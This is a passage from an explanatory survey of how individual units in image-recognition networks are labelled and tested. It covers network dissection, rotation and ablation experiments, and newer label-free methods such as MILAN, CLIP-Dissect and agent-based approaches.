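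The count of concepts has its own bias towards networks with wide layers, which have more chances to match something, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. In their comparison, ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG, an older design with fewer units in its last layer, came first when they divided that number by the number of units. They preferred the plain count because it better reflects how many kinds of thing a network represents. The count also depends on which concepts are treated as different. The 64 concepts in MIT CSAIL's list include "skyscraper" twice, as an object and as a scene.

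### How people rated the labels

IoU measures how much two masks overlap, but not whether a person would accept the resulting label. Bau and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset of photographs from 205 scene categories, because people had already described its units in the 2014 survey of scene networks.

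In that survey, three people had each written a short phrase for a unit and given their confidence in it. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, when nobody agreed, the one with the highest confidence. Workers then judged whether the phrase was valid, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted it. For each interpretable unit, workers looked at 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Phrases from people and from network dissection appeared in random order, and the workers did not know which were which.

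| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages refer only to the interpretable units, meaning those that people had already described successfully. In the fifth layer, 71 per cent of 194 is about 138 units, or 54 per cent of the whole layer. Network dissection may also have found good labels for some of the other 62 units, but the test excluded them.

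This selection also favours the human labels, because each had already been approved once before the comparison, while the labels from network dissection had not. The 91 per cent therefore mainly measures how often a second group of workers agreed with the first, and Bau and colleagues call that row of their results "human consistency". A fairer comparison would have included human phrases that the first workers rejected, and would presumably have shown a smaller gap.

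Zhou and colleagues also break the results down by the kind of thing a unit responds to. In the fifth layer, workers accepted 86 per cent of the automatic labels for scenes and 81 per cent of the human ones, a difference of one unit out of 21. For objects, the largest group with 114 units, they accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels and 90 per cent of the human ones. The automatic labels did much worse for textures, where the figures were 39 and 96 per cent, though there were only 23 such units.

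In the first layer, 36 of the 57 interpretable units responded to colours. Workers accepted the human label for 92 per cent of these and the automatic label for 44 per cent. Broden's short list of colours and textures is one reason for the gap, and the ceiling on IoU may be another. If a colour covers a fifth of all pixels, a unit that responds to it perfectly can score at most about 0.025 for that colour. A less common colour or texture can score higher even if it matches only some of the unit's active pixels.

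These ratings, like the ten-image judgements in the study of object parts, cover only a unit's very strongest responses. The IoU includes all of the top 0.5 per cent of activations, so workers can approve a label that has a low IoU.

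## Testing whether labelled units are special and whether they matter

At each position in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each of the 256 units outputs one number. Network dissection labels the units one by one, but it could just as easily label weighted mixtures of their outputs. If random mixtures matched concepts such as "car" or "grass" as well as single units do, there would be little reason to label units in particular. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that single units have no advantage over random mixtures.

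They started from the usual practice of looking for the images that activate a unit most. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of a layer's activations on image $x$, and $e_i$ for a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The image that most activates unit $i$ is then

$$x'=\arg\max_{x}\,\langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random list $v$, which turned each image's score into a random weighted sum of all the units. They tried this on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet. The top images for a random mixture seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. One mixture, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that a layer's meaning lies in its whole space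 of activations and not in the separate units.

The evidence for this was weak. Szegedy and colleagues judged short rows of the highest-scoring images by eye, and did not count how often units and mixtures produced a recognisable theme. MNIST also contains only ten digits, so the top images for almost any mixture are likely to share a shape.

### The rotation test

In 2017 Bau and colleagues tested the claim by scoring mixtures in the same way as units. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and multiplied the 256 activations at every position by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$. An orthogonal matrix rotates (or reflects) a space without stretching it, and its transpose $Q^{T}$ undoes the rotation. Each channel of the result is a mixture of all 256 units:

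$$r_k(i,j)=\sum_{m=1}^{256} Q_{km}\,A_m(i,j)$$

Call the network up to this layer $f$ and the rest of it $g$, so that the prediction for an image is $g(f(x))$. If the later part first multiplies its input by $Q^{T}$, then

$$g\big(Q^{T}Qf(x)\big)=g(f(x))$$

and every prediction stays exactly as it was. Bau and colleagues then ran network dissection on the rotated channels as if they were units. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the rotated layer should match different concepts but about as many of them. Instead, the number of unique detectors (distinct concepts matched by at least one channel) fell by 80 per cent. They also tried partial rotations, and the count fell further the more they rotated the layer.

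Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds only to cars and one that responds only to dogs, and rotate them by 45 degrees. One new channel is proportional to the sum of the two units, so it fires on both cars and dogs. The other is proportional to the dog unit minus the car unit, so its highest values still fall on dogs, and one of the two clean detectors survives. In a layer with 256 units, the typical weight in a mixture is about 1/16, positive or negative, so a single unit rarely dominates a channel and far fewer detectors survive.

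In their longer account, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and by more in the Places network, which started with more. They also compared the best unit for a concept with the best rotated channel for it. For heads, the rotated channel's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. Judging channels by their top images may be why random mixtures looked so convincing in 2013.

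Zhou and colleagues tested whether the rotated layer works only because the network undoes the rotation. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch, either on the original features or on rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 with the original features and 51.7 with the rotated ones. The later layers could therefore learn the task about equally well from channels that are much harder to label.

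The test is good evidence that the unit axes are special. A plausible reason is that the network sets negative totals to zero separately for each unit, so training does not treat all directions alike. But the test does not show that each unit has one meaning. GoogLeNet's unit 225 fires on both horses and dogs, and a unit like that still adds to the count if its overlap with one concept exceeds 0.04. The test also compares units only with random mixtures, so a mixture with weights chosen for a particular concept might still beat them.

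### Where detectors appear

Bau, Zhou and their colleagues also used the count of unique detectors to compare layers, network designs and ways of training. These comparisons date from 2017. Colours and textures dominate AlexNet's first two layers, and objects and parts become more common in the fifth. The descriptions that people had written for the scene-trained AlexNet show much the same progression:

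| What the unit responds to | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Object detectors make up 4 per cent of the interpretable units in the first layer and 59 per cent in the fifth. In 2020 Bau and colleagues found a similar rise within the top layers of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. Units in the eleventh convolutional layer matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, while units in the last matched 51 objects and 22 parts.

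Of the architectures compared, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues suggest that greater depth helps, but the ranking can't separate the effect of depth from that of width, because the networks differ in both and width alone affects the count. When they tripled the fifth layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers above it, the network gained many more unique detectors, while its accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

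The training task makes a large difference too. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. Bau and colleagues also examined self-supervised networks, which learn from a task that needs no human labels, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colour-restoring network had almost no units for colours, which makes sense because its input had no colour. A network trained to predict the sound for a video frame had some units for people and cars.

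A network trained to caption photographs also developed many object detectors. This fits the general pattern, since captions name objects. But captions are a kind of human label, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn the same detectors without such labels.

Zhou and colleagues also followed units through training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the Places205 photographs. Some units changed their label during training, one from roads to cars and another from roads to aeroplanes. When they trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet further on Places365, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that looked similar, as when a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Of these, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture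 and 18 similar colours.

Different random starting weights had little effect on the number of detectors, but two common training techniques had more. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and an AlexNet trained without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard mean and spread. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns, which would reduce the number of detectors as their random rotation did, but they did not test this. A network with batch normalisation can still have a high count, since ResNet, which uses it, had the most detectors of the designs compared.

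Networks with more unique object detectors also tended to do better when researchers reused their features to recognise human actions. However, the networks formed two clusters, with supervised networks high on both measures and self-supervised ones low on both, so much of the correlation may reflect the benefit of labelled training data. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) add in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that the networks differ in depth and number of units. A larger network could have more detectors and better features without the detectors having improved the features.

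### Do larger networks have clearer units?

The 2017 ranking suggests that newer and larger networks should be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million images from the web. To measure interpretability without a list of concepts, the researchers showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more.

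The researchers collected over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units. With natural photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers (which do not rely on convolution) did slightly worse, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The 80 per cent figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the most and least activating in the dataset. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images.

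This is consistent with the earlier ranking because Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts a layer matches, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues measured how predictable a typical unit is. A wider layer can match more concepts even if no unit is clearer. The 2023 measure is probably more relevant to someone who wants to understand a network unit by unit, and its results give little reason to expect that scale will help.

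### Removing selective units

The rotation test concerns what units respond to, not whether the network uses them. Morcos and colleagues tested use by ablation, and asked whether units that respond to one class more than to the others matter more. They averaged each unit's activation over the images of every class and calculated

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

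where $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean activation for the unit's favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for aeroplanes and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that fires for a single class scores 1, and one with the same average for every class scores 0.

They studied a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the effect on the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. In the MNIST network, a unit's selectivity was barely correlated with the increase in loss (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity in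 the later layers was unrelated to importance. In the ResNet, selective units were no more important than others.

Morcos and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that good networks need selective units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and found that the five with the lowest error on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five with the highest. Batch normalisation, which usually improves a network, made its units less selective. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead people about how a network works.

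That warning applies less directly to network dissection because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the classes a network predicts, and they say their results may not extend to units selective for other features. In a scene classifier, a unit that reliably detects beds could fire for bedrooms, hotel rooms and hospital wards, and so have only moderate class selectivity. They also averaged each unit's activation over the whole map, so a strong response to a small object raises the average only slightly.

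### How an average hides damage

Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and on Places365. They agreed that removing any single unit barely changes overall accuracy, and also measured the change for each class separately. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

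These results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average. With the same number of test images in each of 365 classes,

$$\text{overall drop}=\frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}\text{drop in class }c$$

so a class can lose 50 points and lower the overall figure by only 0.14. If the classifier's job were to find waterfalls, the change would be disastrous, yet someone who looked only at overall accuracy would probably put it down to noise.

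Averaging over classes explains less of the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. That dataset has only ten classes, so a 50-point loss of accuracy in one would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 5 points. The correlation probably has another explanation, such as the different role of units in early layers.

For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since a few classes will do badly by chance. But when the researchers removed random rotated directions instead of units, the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy. Individual units therefore carry more class-specific information than arbitrary mixtures of units do, which is consistent with the label-based results of the rotation test.

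The damage also depended on what a unit responded to. Selectivity was still a poor predictor of the overall drop in accuracy, but removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, using only the unit's IoU scores for Broden's concepts. After training on units from three AlexNets, it was right for 38.7 per cent of the units in two others, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a uniform guess among 365 classes. Predictions from class selectivity did about as well, at 38.1 per cent. This is some of the better evidence that a unit's concept scores are related to how the network uses it, though the prediction was wrong for most units.

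### Removing the units that matter to one class

Bau and colleagues carried the class-by-class approach further in 2020. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each class, they removed the units one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy on that class fell. They used training images for the ranking and separate validation images to measure the effect of removing groups of units, so that chance patterns in the validation images could not affect the ranking. The four most important units for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

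| Units removed, out of 512 | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, the same measure as for the aeroplane unit. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 53.5 per cent means it recognises only about 7 in 100 ski resorts. With just the 20 most important units left, it identifies ski resorts nearly as well as the full network, although it can hardly classify anything else.

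The pattern held across the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0 per cent for that class, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points on average. A network with hundreds of units in a layer seems to depend on a fairly small group of them to recognise any one scene.

Removing the 20 units lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, which Bau and colleagues describe as slight. Across 365 classes, that average adds up to a net loss of about 256 points. "Ski resort" can't have lost more than 100 of them, so more than half of the net loss must have fallen on other classes. These probably included other snowy or mountainous scenes, which would use some of the same units. Units can matter to several classes, and those among the four most important for many classes tended to match their concepts better than units that mattered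 to only one class or to none.

The same units' responses changed when the researchers fooled the classifier. They altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for people to notice, but the network now classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less than before, and units for beds and sofas responded although the photograph showed neither. Over 1,000 altered images, the units whose responses changed most were those that mattered to the original class or to the false one.

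These experiments rank units only by how much performance drops when each is removed, and researchers look at the labels afterwards. A ski-resort detector could sensibly use "snow" and "mountain" units, but the result would be the same if the "snow" unit actually responded to any large white area.

Bau and colleagues came closer to testing the labels themselves, using a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to generate pictures of outdoor scenes with churches. They switched off the 20 units that best matched "tree" by IoU, which reduced the area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units could add a door to a building but almost never to the sky or a tree. The labels therefore predicted what would change in the picture. Nearly half of the tree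 area remained, however, so other units also produced trees.

### What removing one unit can miss

Suppose a network has two units for beds and needs only one of them to recognise a bedroom. Removing either unit alone would change nothing, so a ranking of units by the effect of removing each one would put both near the bottom. If both were removed, the network could no longer recognise the bedroom. A low score in a single-unit test may therefore mean either that the network does not use the unit or that another unit can replace it.

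The 2018 reply partly addressed this problem by removing units in sequence. At each step, the researchers removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class, given the units already gone. This can reveal the second bed unit once the first is gone, although it may still miss a pair if neither unit matters alone. On average across the Places classes, removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect. Bau and colleagues' 2020 ranking used single removals, so it could have missed such pairs. But their network kept most of its accuracy on a class without the 492 lowest-ranked units, so it rarely needed any backups among them while the top 20 were in place.

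Redundancy may also account for some of the results of Morcos and colleagues. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) generated an image to activate one unit strongly while keeping the average activation of the other units in the layer low. They then measured the share of units in the layer that still responded more strongly than the target. In the early layers of a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, this share was high for class-selective units and low for the others, though the relationship weakened in deeper layers. Chen and colleagues concluded that other units could replace the selective ones, which would explain why removing the selective units did little harm.

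But their measure compares raw activations, and units differ in scale. A unit whose activations are always small will have many stronger neighbours even if none of them carries the same information. The relationship also disappeared when Chen and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Removing a selective unit together with its supposed replacements would be a more direct test.

Training can change how widely a network spreads information across its units. The 2018 reply tested a version of AlexNet trained with dropout on half the units in its last convolutional layer. Removing any single unit from that layer did little harm to accuracy on any class. Network dissection also found far fewer interpretable units there, and the network's overall accuracy was 2 per cent lower. The layer below became more sensitive to the loss of single units, which suggests that some of the specialised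 information had moved there.

The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues tested whether fixing a unit at its average activation would be gentler than setting it to zero, and found that the average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. This is likely because zero is a unit's normal value when its pattern is absent, whereas a constant average acts like a faint trace of the pattern in every picture.

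Reviews of this debate also describe mixed results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions a 2018 replication in which removing single units reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity was beneficial. It also cites work on units selective for edge orientation, where removing the most selective units hurt accuracy more than removing the least selective. The effect of removing selective units evidently depends on the kind of selectivity, and class selectivity is only one kind.

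Removing a unit in these experiments shows how much a trained network depends on it, but not whether networks need to develop such units in the first place. The rest of the network has already adjusted to the unit's presence. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts how Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead. They added a penalty for class selectivity to the loss, so that networks learned their task with less selective units. In a follow-up study, they found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural-looking corruptions of their images. The penalty acts on selectivity for the output classes, so a unit that detects wheels or beds and serves many classes could largely escape it.

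## Labelling units without hand-drawn masks

Network dissection can't label a unit "splashes of water" unless someone has outlined splashes in the images it uses. Since 2022, researchers have published several methods that need no outlines and instead use labels for whole images, written descriptions, or models trained on large collections of images and text.

### Sorting whole images

INVERT stays closest to network dissection. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, start from images that come with a list of the concepts in them but no outlines. They treat a unit as a function that gives one number per image, which for a convolutional unit usually means averaging the activation map. The program scores each concept by how well this number separates the images that contain it from those that don't. The score is called the area under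 the curve (AUC):

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{k,c}=P\big(q_k(x^{+})>q_k(x^{-})\big)$$

Here $q_k(x)$ is the number unit $k$ gives image $x$, $x^{+}$ is a random image with concept $c$, and $x^{-}$ is a random image without it. Suppose a unit gives 5 and 2 to two images with dogs, and 4, 1 and 0 to three images without. The dog image has the higher number in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A unit that responded equally to every image would score about 0.5.

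A concept's rarity does not lower AUC as it lowers IoU, because AUC always compares one image that contains the concept with one that doesn't. But as with the Monarch neuron, a unit can score well on a rare concept and still respond more often to other things.

INVERT can also combine concepts using AND, OR and NOT. Given $n$ concepts, the program adds their $n$ negations and keeps the $B$ terms that score best. It then combines each of these with all $2n$ terms, once with AND and once with OR, which makes $4Bn$ new formulas to score. With 1,000 concepts and $B=5$, that is 20,000 formulas for each added term. People still have to label which concepts each image contains, but this takes much less time than tracing the objects.

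### Descriptions from people

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) described each unit with a short phrase, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", instead of a label from a fixed list of concepts. To train their method, MILAN, they collected the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. They highlighted the regions where the activation was in the unit's top 1 per cent, and three crowd workers per unit described in a sentence what those regions showed. The 60,000 descriptions cost about $4,800, at 8 cents each.

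For a new unit, MILAN takes the same input, 15 images with highlighted regions, written $E$. A captioning model estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe these regions with the phrase $d$. A separate language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use that phrase for any unit at all. The program generates 50 likely phrases and picks the one with the highest value of

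$$\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d)$$

The second term penalizes stock phrases. Suppose the captioning model gives "colour patterns" a probability of 0.02 and "splashes of water" 0.015, but annotators use the first for one unit in 100 and the second for one in 10,000. The scores are about −3.0 and −2.4, so the more specific phrase scores higher.

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare MILAN's phrases with human descriptions of units in four networks left out of its training data. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, the captioning model without the second term between 0.27 and 0.34, and the segmentation-based version of network dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. Some of MILAN's lead over network dissection probably comes from style, because MILAN learned from the same kind of annotators and writes phrases, while network dissection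 gives one word.

The human descriptions of these networks agreed with each other at only 0.17 to 0.27, lower than MILAN's agreement with them. This doesn't mean MILAN is better than a person, because a captioning model may score well by using the most common wording. Across the team's tests, MILAN used about 1,000 different words, while the annotators used 4,600. *DeViL* (2023), a later captioning method trained on the same descriptions, raised the average score slightly, from 0.362 to 0.382.

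MILAN's mistakes tend to involve things that its annotators rarely described. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a unit that responds to brass instruments and other objects, and it left cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. In another case, it described the athletes in a picture when the highlighted region was the crowd.

The phrases can still be useful for finding units to remove. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the object's name printed in a corner, and tested it on pictures with random names. Accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's phrases mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of those units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points. The researchers used the test pictures to choose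 how many units to delete, and a rule that did not use those pictures would have deleted eight, for a gain of 3.1 points.

### Matching activations to a list of words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces both image labels and descriptions of units with CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of images paired with text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its own text similar, and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar.

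The inputs are the network under study, any set of images, and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The program multiplies the embedding of image $x_i$ by that of word $t_m$ to get a similarity $P_{i,m}$, and converts the similarities into the probability that CLIP would choose this word for this image:

$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{10P_{i,m}}}{\sum_{n}e^{10P_{i,n}}}$$

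It also runs every image through the network under study and averages each activation map to one number. The images that activate unit $k$ most get a weight $h_{ik}$, which falls evenly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images get a weight of zero. The fit between the unit and a word is

$$F_k(t_m)=\prod_i\big[1+h_{ik}\,(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1)\big]$$

An image with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect, while an image with weight 1 would contribute the word's full probability. The final score compares this fit with the average fit over the set $C$ of all units in the layer:

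$$\text{score}_k(t_m)=\log F_k(t_m)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}F_j(t_m)\Big)$$

The label is the word with the highest score. Subtracting the second term plays the same role as in MILAN, because it gives a low score to words that suit most units in the layer.

A small made-up example shows the calculation. It uses three images, the words "car" and "street", and rounder weights than the real ones.

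| Image | Average activation | Weight | Similarity to "car" | Similarity to "street" | p("car") | p("street") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a lawn | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Car in a street | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Empty street | 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For "car", the first image contributes 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 − 1) = 0.82 and the second 1 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 1) = 0.68, so the fit is 0.82 × 0.68 ≈ 0.56. For "street" it is 0.28 × 0.52 ≈ 0.15. Suppose the layer has one other unit, which gives the empty street a weight of 0.9 and the car in a street 0.8. Its fits are about 0.19 for "car" and 0.43 for "street". The averages over both units are 0.37 for "car" and 0.29 for "street". The first unit's scores are log(0.56/0.37) ≈ 0.4 for "car" and log(0.15/0.29) ≈ −0.7 for "street", so it gets the label "car".

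The real weights have very unequal effects, although they look almost equal. With 20,000 words, the average probability of a word is 0.00005. When probabilities are that small, a change in the word's probability moves the score in proportion to $h/(1-h)$, which is 499 for the top image and about 32 for the hundredth. The top image therefore counts roughly 15 times as much as the hundredth.

The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the matching function. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the names of the ImageNet classes. With those names as the word list, the function described above gave the exact class name for 77 per cent of the units, averaged over four sets of probing images. Plain cosine similarity between activations and CLIP similarities was right for 10 per cent, probably because it gives too much weight to images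 that barely activate the unit.

On the same kind of test, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58 per cent of 267 output units in a scene classifier, and network dissection 44 per cent. The class names of these units all appear in Broden, and both methods could use Broden's images and list of concepts, but only network dissection used the human labels. On the ImageNet classifier, CLIP-Dissect's labels were also closer in meaning to the class names than MILAN's were. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and network dissection over four hours.

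Output units are easier to label than hidden units because each is trained to respond to one named class. For hidden units, two evaluators looked at the ten images that activated each unit most strongly and judged whether the label matched. Their average score was 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1. Crowd workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words.

CLIP-Dissect can label a unit with a concept that no probing image shows. Using a set of small photographs that included no dogs or birds, it gave the right breed for 46 of 118 output units for dogs and the right species for 22 of 59 for birds. Presumably CLIP could tell which of the available pictures looked most like a heron, for example. The result is impressive, but it means that a label may name something the unit was never tested on.

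People still choose the words on the list, though changing it only means editing a text file. The text in CLIP's training data is the larger human contribution. Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may work poorly on specialised images such as astronomical ones, which CLIP does not handle well.

### What one number per image leaves out

Averaging an activation map discards where in the image the unit fired. A 49-cell map has an average of 1 whether one cell is 49 and the rest are zero or every cell is 1. In the first case the unit may have found a small object and in the second a uniform background, but CLIP-Dissect and INVERT receive the same number for both. In the worked example, the unit labelled "car" could have responded to wheels or to shadows under the cars without changing the calculation.

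Labels are least accurate for low-level units. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a unit that probably responds to blue, and "zebra" to one that probably responds to stripes. It missed that another unit responds to white backgrounds. For these units, Oikarinen and Weng used the largest value in the map instead of the average, which picks up small objects better but also discards location. Network dissection would have compared where the unit responded with where the stripes were.

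MILAN keeps this information, because its captioning model receives the highlighted regions along with the images. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) does something similar without training a captioning model. It gives GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, pictures for one channel of a VGG-16 with heatmaps of where the channel responds. One channel's pictures showed cassette tapes and birdhouses. The heatmaps covered the tapes' reels and the birdhouses' entrances, and GPT-4o named the concept "circular holes or openings with a distinct rim". Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations built from such names, which tests readability more than whether the channel responds to other round holes.

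### Trying a label on new pictures

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect choose a label from a unit's existing responses but don't test whether the label predicts new ones. A program that can generate pictures can run that test.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which labels each unit separately. It adds cropped parts of images to the probing set, so that small details can fill a picture. A captioning model describes the images and crops that activate the unit most, and GPT condenses the descriptions into a few candidate labels. An image generator then draws pictures for each candidate, and the program keeps the candidate whose pictures score best on the unit's activations. The method needs no annotations for the unit and no word list, but its three models learned from text and captioned pictures that took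 human labour to produce.

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the choice of experiments to a multimodal language model, at first a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The model writes code that calls a set of tools, reads the unit's activations and decides what to try next. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor whose tools are based on MAIA's. They can:

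- retrieve the images that activate a unit most;
- generate pictures from a written prompt;
- edit an existing picture;
- summarise what a group of images has in common;
- describe the regions where the unit is active.

If a unit's strongest images all showed red sports cars, for example, the agent could propose "red cars" and then generate an image of the same car in blue, or of a red tomato. The activations would show whether colour, shape or the combination matters. A single CLIP comparison can't settle this when every red object in the probing set is a car. As with Describe-and-Dissect, the human labelling is in the models' training data. The agent can also test only hypotheses that its language model proposes and its image generator can draw.

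The extra experiments take time. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider such agents too resource-intensive to use on the thousands of features in their networks, so they first select a few dozen that matter for the task and name only those. They also want a person to check the names afterwards.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop, which begins with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and 50 photographs of each class. It puts the five classes that activate the unit most on a scoreboard, along with five random classes. A fairly small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and their average activation becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept that generalises from the best three, and the highest-scoring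 concept on the board becomes the label. One unit started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with the label "weightlifting", which scored higher than the final proposal, "table-based exercise".

On average, the loop produced the winning label for 25 per cent of units, and the other 75 per cent kept an ImageNet class name. Human labelling therefore still strongly influences the result through the starting list. In one case, Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute LINE's failure to find a feature for graduation clothes to that list, because none of the ImageNet names on the board pointed towards it.

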